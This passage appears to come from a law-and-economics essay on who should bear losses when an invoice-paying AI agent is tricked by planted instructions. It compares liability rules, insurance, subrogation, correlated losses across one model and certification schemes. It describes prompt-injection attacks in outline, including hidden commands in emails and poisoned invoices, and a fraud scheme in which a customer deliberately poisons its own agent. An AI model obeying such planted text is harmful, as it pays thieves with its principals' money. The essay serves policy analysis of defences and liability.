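Hardening costs $1,000. It saves $6,000 if nobody makes the calls, but only $600 if the distributor makes them. The cheapest arrangement is therefore for the distributor to make the calls and the developer to skip the hardening.

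That answer depends heavily on its assumptions. Much of the cost of hardening is fixed, so a large developer might pay far less than $1,000 per customer. If it paid less than $600, it would be best to have both precautions. Some deployers will also skip the calls regardless of the law, and a developer selling a standard product has to harden it for everyone or no one. If more than about 7% of customers skip the calls, hardening the product for all of them is worth $1,000 each. Real safeguards also vary widely around the assumed 50%, as Anthropic's test results show.

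A consumer whose agent shops at hundreds of websites can't make the check, because they have no file of known suppliers and nobody to telephone. Without the check, and with the other figures unchanged, only the $12,000 and $7,000 rows remain, and the developer becomes the cheapest avoider. A consumer would normally have much less at stake, but the reasoning is the same. If a consumer has a 2% chance of losing $900, hardening is worthwhile when it costs less than $9 per user.

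### Full cover for a compromised system

Suppose a court treats the theft as computer fraud, the distributor's policy covers all $600,000, and the premium is the same whether or not anyone makes the calls. The calls then cost the distributor $3,000 and save it nothing. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Without the calls, the insurer's expected cost rises from $1,200 to $12,000, and the insurer will eventually recover the difference by raising everyone's premiums.

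Insurers commonly respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. The check reduces the chance of a theft by 1.8 percentage points, so it is worth $3,000 to the distributor only if the distributor bears at least about $167,000 of the loss. With a $25,000 deductible, the check is worth $450. A $100,000 limit like the one in SJ Computers leaves $500,000 uninsured, which makes the check worth $9,000.

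A policy with both covers can encourage the opposite behaviour. Suppose an employee's involvement in the check would move any remaining loss from the large computer-fraud cover to the $100,000 social-engineering cover. The distributor would then pay $3,000 for the calls and bear an expected uninsured loss of $1,000. If it dropped the check and let the agent pay unsupervised, it might bear nothing. Dropping the check makes financial sense if the distributor thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of winning a computer-fraud claim and would recover nothing if the claim failed. Its chances would not be that good under the wording in SJ Computers, but they might be under a policy with broader computer-fraud wording. An insurer could remove this incentive by promising that nobody will lose cover because an employee tried to verify a payment.

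Treating the agent as a compromised system encourages deployers to keep original emails and detailed logs, since a hidden command in them is their best evidence of computer fraud. It does little to encourage developers to make agents safer, because a customer with full cover and a flat premium has no reason to pay extra for a safer one.

### Liability for an erring employee

If the law treats a firm's agent like an employee and the agent pays out a client's $600,000, the firm may have to replace the money. An uninsured firm would then choose the check, because $4,200 is less than $12,000. It would also have reason to limit the agent's powers and supervise it.

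Whether a firm must pay for harm when it isn't at fault affects how much it uses the agent. Suppose the agent saves a firm $4,000 a year in wages. Under a negligence rule, a firm that spends $3,000 on the check has met its duty of care, so it keeps $1,000 and its clients bear the remaining $1,200 of expected loss. Together, the firm and its clients are $200 worse off than without the agent. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the full $4,200 for the check and the expected loss, so it would keep its clerk. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally have this weakness, because they control how carefully people do something but not how often. Lior prefers strict liability for this reason.

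Small firms are a problem for either rule. A bookkeeping firm with assets of $150,000 cannot lose more than that, so the check is worth only $2,700 to it and it won't spend $3,000. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists vicarious liability among the remedies, because an employer can usually pay more than its employee. That remedy fails when the employer has little more money than the employee.

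The developer is again under little pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to the whole chain of companies behind an agent and warns that any party not exposed to a loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. Deployers could demand safer agents from developers, but small deployers may struggle to tell which agents are safer.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding principals liable will not be enough, and that the law will also need ways to give agents themselves incentives, as it does with employees. It assumes that agents will have their own goals and pursue them in ways their principals can't predict. Prompt injection doesn't fit that assumption well, because the harmful goal comes from the attacker. Penalizing an agent is unlikely to prevent the harm if the agent can't tell whose instructions it is processing.

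A negligence rule can also discourage good record-keeping, because a log might show that the agent had flagged a new account and nobody checked it. Trout and colleagues report that companies and their insurers have buried the findings of investigations for fear of creating evidence of negligence, including in cyber insurance. Strict liability weakens this motive because the firm pays regardless of what the log shows. The firm would also want the log if it planned to claim on its insurance or sue the developer.

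### Liability for a defective product

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who expect product liability to make developers design safer agents. Some would also let courts take away profits a company made unjustly at others' expense. In the hypothetical, a developer that had to pay for every theft would harden its agent, because spending $1,000 would save it $6,000.

But a distributor that always got its money back would stop making the calls, and the total cost would be $7,000 instead of $4,200. In Shavell's model, victims who expect full compensation take no care. The traditional solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. The distributor would then make the calls to protect its claim. The developer's expected liability would be only $1,200, so it would rightly decide against hardening.

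Most American states now reduce a careless claimant's damages instead of refusing them, and the reduction can be too small to make the claimant take precautions. Suppose the developer has already hardened the agent, and a distributor that skips the check must bear 40% of any loss. Its expected share is $2,400 a year, which is less than the $3,000 cost of the calls, so it skips them. Making the calls would save it money only if its share exceeded half.

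All this assumes that the developer actually pays damages. The developer usually has a contract with the deployer, and the economic loss rule leaves the deployer few claims outside it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, hardening can save the developer at most $240 a year in damages for a customer paying $24,000 a year. Developers will rely more on their contracts if courts make tort liability harder to escape.

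A cap does little harm if customers understand what they are buying. Shavell explains that well-informed customers will pay less for a risky product, so the seller has reason to make it safe even without liability. A distributor that makes the calls would pay up to $600 a year for a hardened agent, and one that can't make them would pay up to $6,000. Attack success rates have fallen far while these caps were in force, which suggests that competition has some effect. But published tests mostly measure models, while a distributor needs to know about the finished product, including its tools and settings.

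*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the contract also doesn't help a client whose money is gone. It adds that the person who approves the final step can be held responsible instead of the designer of the component that caused the error. A developer worried about product liability could add an approval button to every payment mainly to shift blame to whoever clicks it, which would protect the developer much more than the money.

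### Treating the payment as the user's own act

If the payment counts as the distributor's own act and the distributor has no insurance, it bears the whole loss. It will therefore make the calls, so the total cost will be $4,200. On these figures, the tool reading works as well for a business as any other rule.

It works badly for the consumer, who bears the loss and can do almost nothing about it. The developer can halve the risk but has no liability to avoid, so the total stays at $12,000 unless the consumer knows enough to choose a safer agent. She might reasonably stop using the agent, even if it would have been worth having after $1,000 of hardening.

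The reading also gives the developer a reason to appear less in control. The developer could run the software on customers' machines, as Perplexity did with part of its shopping agent, or leave every permission for the customer to set. Neither change makes the agent safer, and inexperienced customers are likely to choose worse settings than the developer would. Banks would have less reason to question a strange payment, although Article 4A still makes a bank bear some losses if its security procedure is unreasonable.

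### How subrogation connects the readings

The party that pays first does not always bear the final loss. Subrogation gives an insurer that has paid a claim its policyholder's right to sue whoever was legally responsible. An insurer could accept that the agent was a compromised system, pay the distributor $600,000, and then sue the developer for selling a defective product. If the developer is also insured, the dispute is effectively between two insurers, and the developer's insurer may argue that the distributor, like a careless employer, supervised its agent badly.

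In principle, subrogation corrects the main fault of full insurance by sending the cost back to a developer that should have done more. But the insurer gets only the rights its policyholder had. If the distributor agreed to a $24,000 cap before the theft, that cap generally binds the insurer too. The economic loss rule also applies to the insurer as it would to the distributor. Some contracts waive subrogation entirely.

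If the distributor received only $100,000 under its social-engineering cover, the insurer may not receive even the $24,000. In many states, a policyholder must be fully compensated before its insurer can share in a recovery, unless the policy provides otherwise. The insurer also cannot sue the distributor for neglecting the calls, because an insurer generally cannot sue its own policyholder over the risk it insured.

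Lawsuits are also an expensive way to create incentives. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. A single capped claim would rarely justify paying for expert witnesses and a fight over the developer's logs. An insurer with 500 similar claims against one developer is in a stronger position, since the caps would total $12 million. The insurer could also tell customers that it will charge more to cover that developer's agent, which might worry the developer more than a lawsuit.

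### Whether insurers can restore the incentive

If an insurer can observe what its policyholders do, insurance need not make them careless. In Shavell's model, the premium then equals the expected loss given the care the policyholder takes. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover would cost the distributor $12,000 without the check and $1,200 with it. The distributor would make the calls to save $10,800 in premium, just as an uninsured company would make them to avoid the loss.

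Actual discounts are smaller. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. On a $12,000 premium, a 25% discount would save the distributor $3,000, exactly what the calls cost, so it would have no financial reason to make them. A 40% discount would leave it $1,800 ahead.

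An insurer also has to know whether the calls happen. Trout and colleagues complain that annual questionnaires go out of date and that policyholders often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They want insurers to test agents regularly and, later, to get data from model companies about which safeguards a customer has switched on and how many payments its agent makes. That would make the customer's care much easier to observe. But a model company might hesitate to share this data, because an insurer could use it against the company in a subrogation claim.

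The record of cyber insurance gives limited grounds for optimism. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for the AI insurer AIUC, acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security. One reason is that insurance can encourage criminals, since a ransomware gang may demand more from a company whose insurer will pay. Zhu draws on models that treat the policyholder, the attacker and the insurer as players in a single game, because each adjusts to the others.

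Trout and colleagues still think good insurers make a difference. The best-performing 25% of large American cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market's. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the best and worst 25% grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with nearly 250% across the economy.

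None of this proves that insurance made anyone safer. An insurer can achieve a low loss ratio by choosing careful customers or charging more, and the German businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful. The figures are better evidence that some insurers can recognise good security than that they can improve their customers' security.

Malpractice insurance for American anaesthetists is a more encouraging case. In a shared programme, the profession analysed insurers' claims files to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for cover. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say the programme is widely thought to be a major reason. Unlike the anaesthetists' insurers, though, insurers of AI agents face thieves who will invent new ways to defeat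 precautions.

### When one model serves thousands of policyholders

Insurance depends on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies like the distributor that all make the calls, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of losing $600,000 to theft. The insurer expects 20 thefts a year, costing $12 million. If the thefts are independent, there will almost never be more than 40 in a year, so $24 million would cover a very bad year.

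Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model. In most years no attack succeeds, but once in fifty years a thief finds text that manipulates the model and robs 1,000 of them before the developer can respond. The average loss is still $12 million a year, but the loss in the bad year is $600 million. The insurer must have that money available or buy reinsurance, and its customers pay for it either way.

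Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) repeats what an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times*, that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. The size of the claims matters more than their number, since 10,000 claims would total $400 million at $40,000 each but $6 billion at $600,000 each.

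Trout and colleagues give some reasons to think the danger is manageable so far. Model companies run several families of models with different weaknesses and can often fix a flaw quickly. Many businesses keep a backup provider. A backup helps much more with an outage than with a theft, because switching models does not recover the stolen money.

The call-back check helps limit linked losses, an advantage that the yearly averages don't show. A planted instruction that fools every copy of a model still has to get past 1,000 separate telephone calls. Hardening makes successful attacks rarer, but one that succeeds may work everywhere. An insurer worried about linked losses should therefore give a larger discount for the check than its effect on a single policyholder would justify.

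Insurers mostly limit their exposure through low coverage limits and exclusions. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model for now, but concede that it is often impossible to distinguish these failures from a deployer's own mistakes without good logs.

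That exclusion could remove most of the cover for prompt injection. Almost every successful attack exploits a weakness in the model, so an insurer could call almost any theft a model failure. The distributor would answer that it lost the money because its agent could change bank details without approval, but that is awkward for a policyholder to have to prove. A workable exclusion would apply only when the same attack hits more than a stated number of companies within a stated period.

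Court rulings can also cause losses on many policies at once. The first appeal court to decide whether manipulating an agent with planted text counts as unauthorised access will affect thousands of policies, including many that insurers priced on the assumption of a different answer. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

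One proposal for disasters too large for ordinary insurers is a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies and backed by the government. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Ordinary insurance covers about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Invoice fraud is unlikely to need government money, but a mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' security.

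### Compulsory, standards-based and automatic insurance

*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers three ways to make sure an agent's victims get paid. The person or company behind the agent, its sponsor, could bear full liability, every agent could carry liability insurance, or each agent could have money set aside as collateral. The paper recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually towards insurance and collateral, partly because a liable sponsor would keep the agent under tight control. For an agent that pays invoices, tight control is mostly a benefit.

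Compulsory insurance would help with the bookkeeper whose assets are only $150,000. Its clients would be paid, and if the premium depended on whether the bookkeeper made the calls, it would have a reason to make them. With a flat premium, it would have even less reason than it has without insurance. If every agent had to have a policy, someone would have to decide what counts as one agent when a company can start a thousand copies in a minute. It would be simpler to require insurance for businesses that let agents handle other people's money.

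Collateral avoids the need to trust an insurer, but it is expensive. If a business's cost of capital is 8% a year, setting aside $600,000 for one agent costs $48,000 a year, four times the expected loss without precautions. Insurance is cheaper because many policyholders can share one reserve, as long as they do not all need it at once.

Trout and colleagues favour insurance tied to technical standards. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its mark became an informal condition of getting insurance, and building codes later adopted many of its requirements. An equivalent for agents would let an insurer rely on a certificate instead of inspecting every customer. AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, and requires agents to pass tests as well as have documented safeguards.

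This seems the most promising of the proposals, because it deals directly with the insurer's difficulty in seeing how careful a company is. A standard for payment agents could require a hold on any newly changed account, which an auditor can test in an afternoon. Resistance to planted text is harder to certify, since a thief can invent a new attack the day after the audit. A company that writes the standard, audits against it and sells the insurance also has mixed incentives, because a strict standard reduces its claims but a lenient one attracts customers. Trout and colleagues themselves warn against giving certified companies blanket immunity from liability, which would remove those companies' reason to take any precaution the standard doesn't require.

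Hua and colleagues propose automating the claims process. The company providing an agent registers a promise, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and deposits money to back it. Software records what the agent does and produces a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the record. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier checks the record against the promise, and if the agent broke it, the system pays the user automatically. The provider also loses if it fails to produce a matching record within three days, so it can't defeat a claim by withholding the record.

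Such a scheme would avoid most of the legal argument over the $600,000 invoice, because the only question would be whether the agent paid an account that was not on the list. Nobody would have to decide whether the thief deceived the agent or broke into it, or whether the agent resembles an employee. The agent would have to be unable to edit the list, and in this design it is, because changing the list means registering a new promise. That would be tedious for a company whose suppliers often change banks.

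In tests on three sets of simulated tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions in a structured form. Its false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%. A rule about approved accounts should be easier to check than many of the rules in these tests, but an error rate anywhere near 7% would be too high for an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a year.

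Automatic payment also creates a new kind of moral hazard. A dishonest customer could send its own agent a poisoned invoice, have an accomplice collect the $600,000, and then claim another $600,000 from the provider. Hua and colleagues accept that users may provoke violations on purpose, but reply that an agent should keep its promises regardless. The claimant's deposit wouldn't prevent this, because it deters only false claims and this claim would be true. A provider would therefore have to keep automatic payouts small, or have a person investigate the large ones as an ordinary insurer does. It would also need a reserve big enough for many claims at once. The system pays claims in the order they arrive, so after an attack that fooled hundreds of agents, late claimants would wait until the provider added money.
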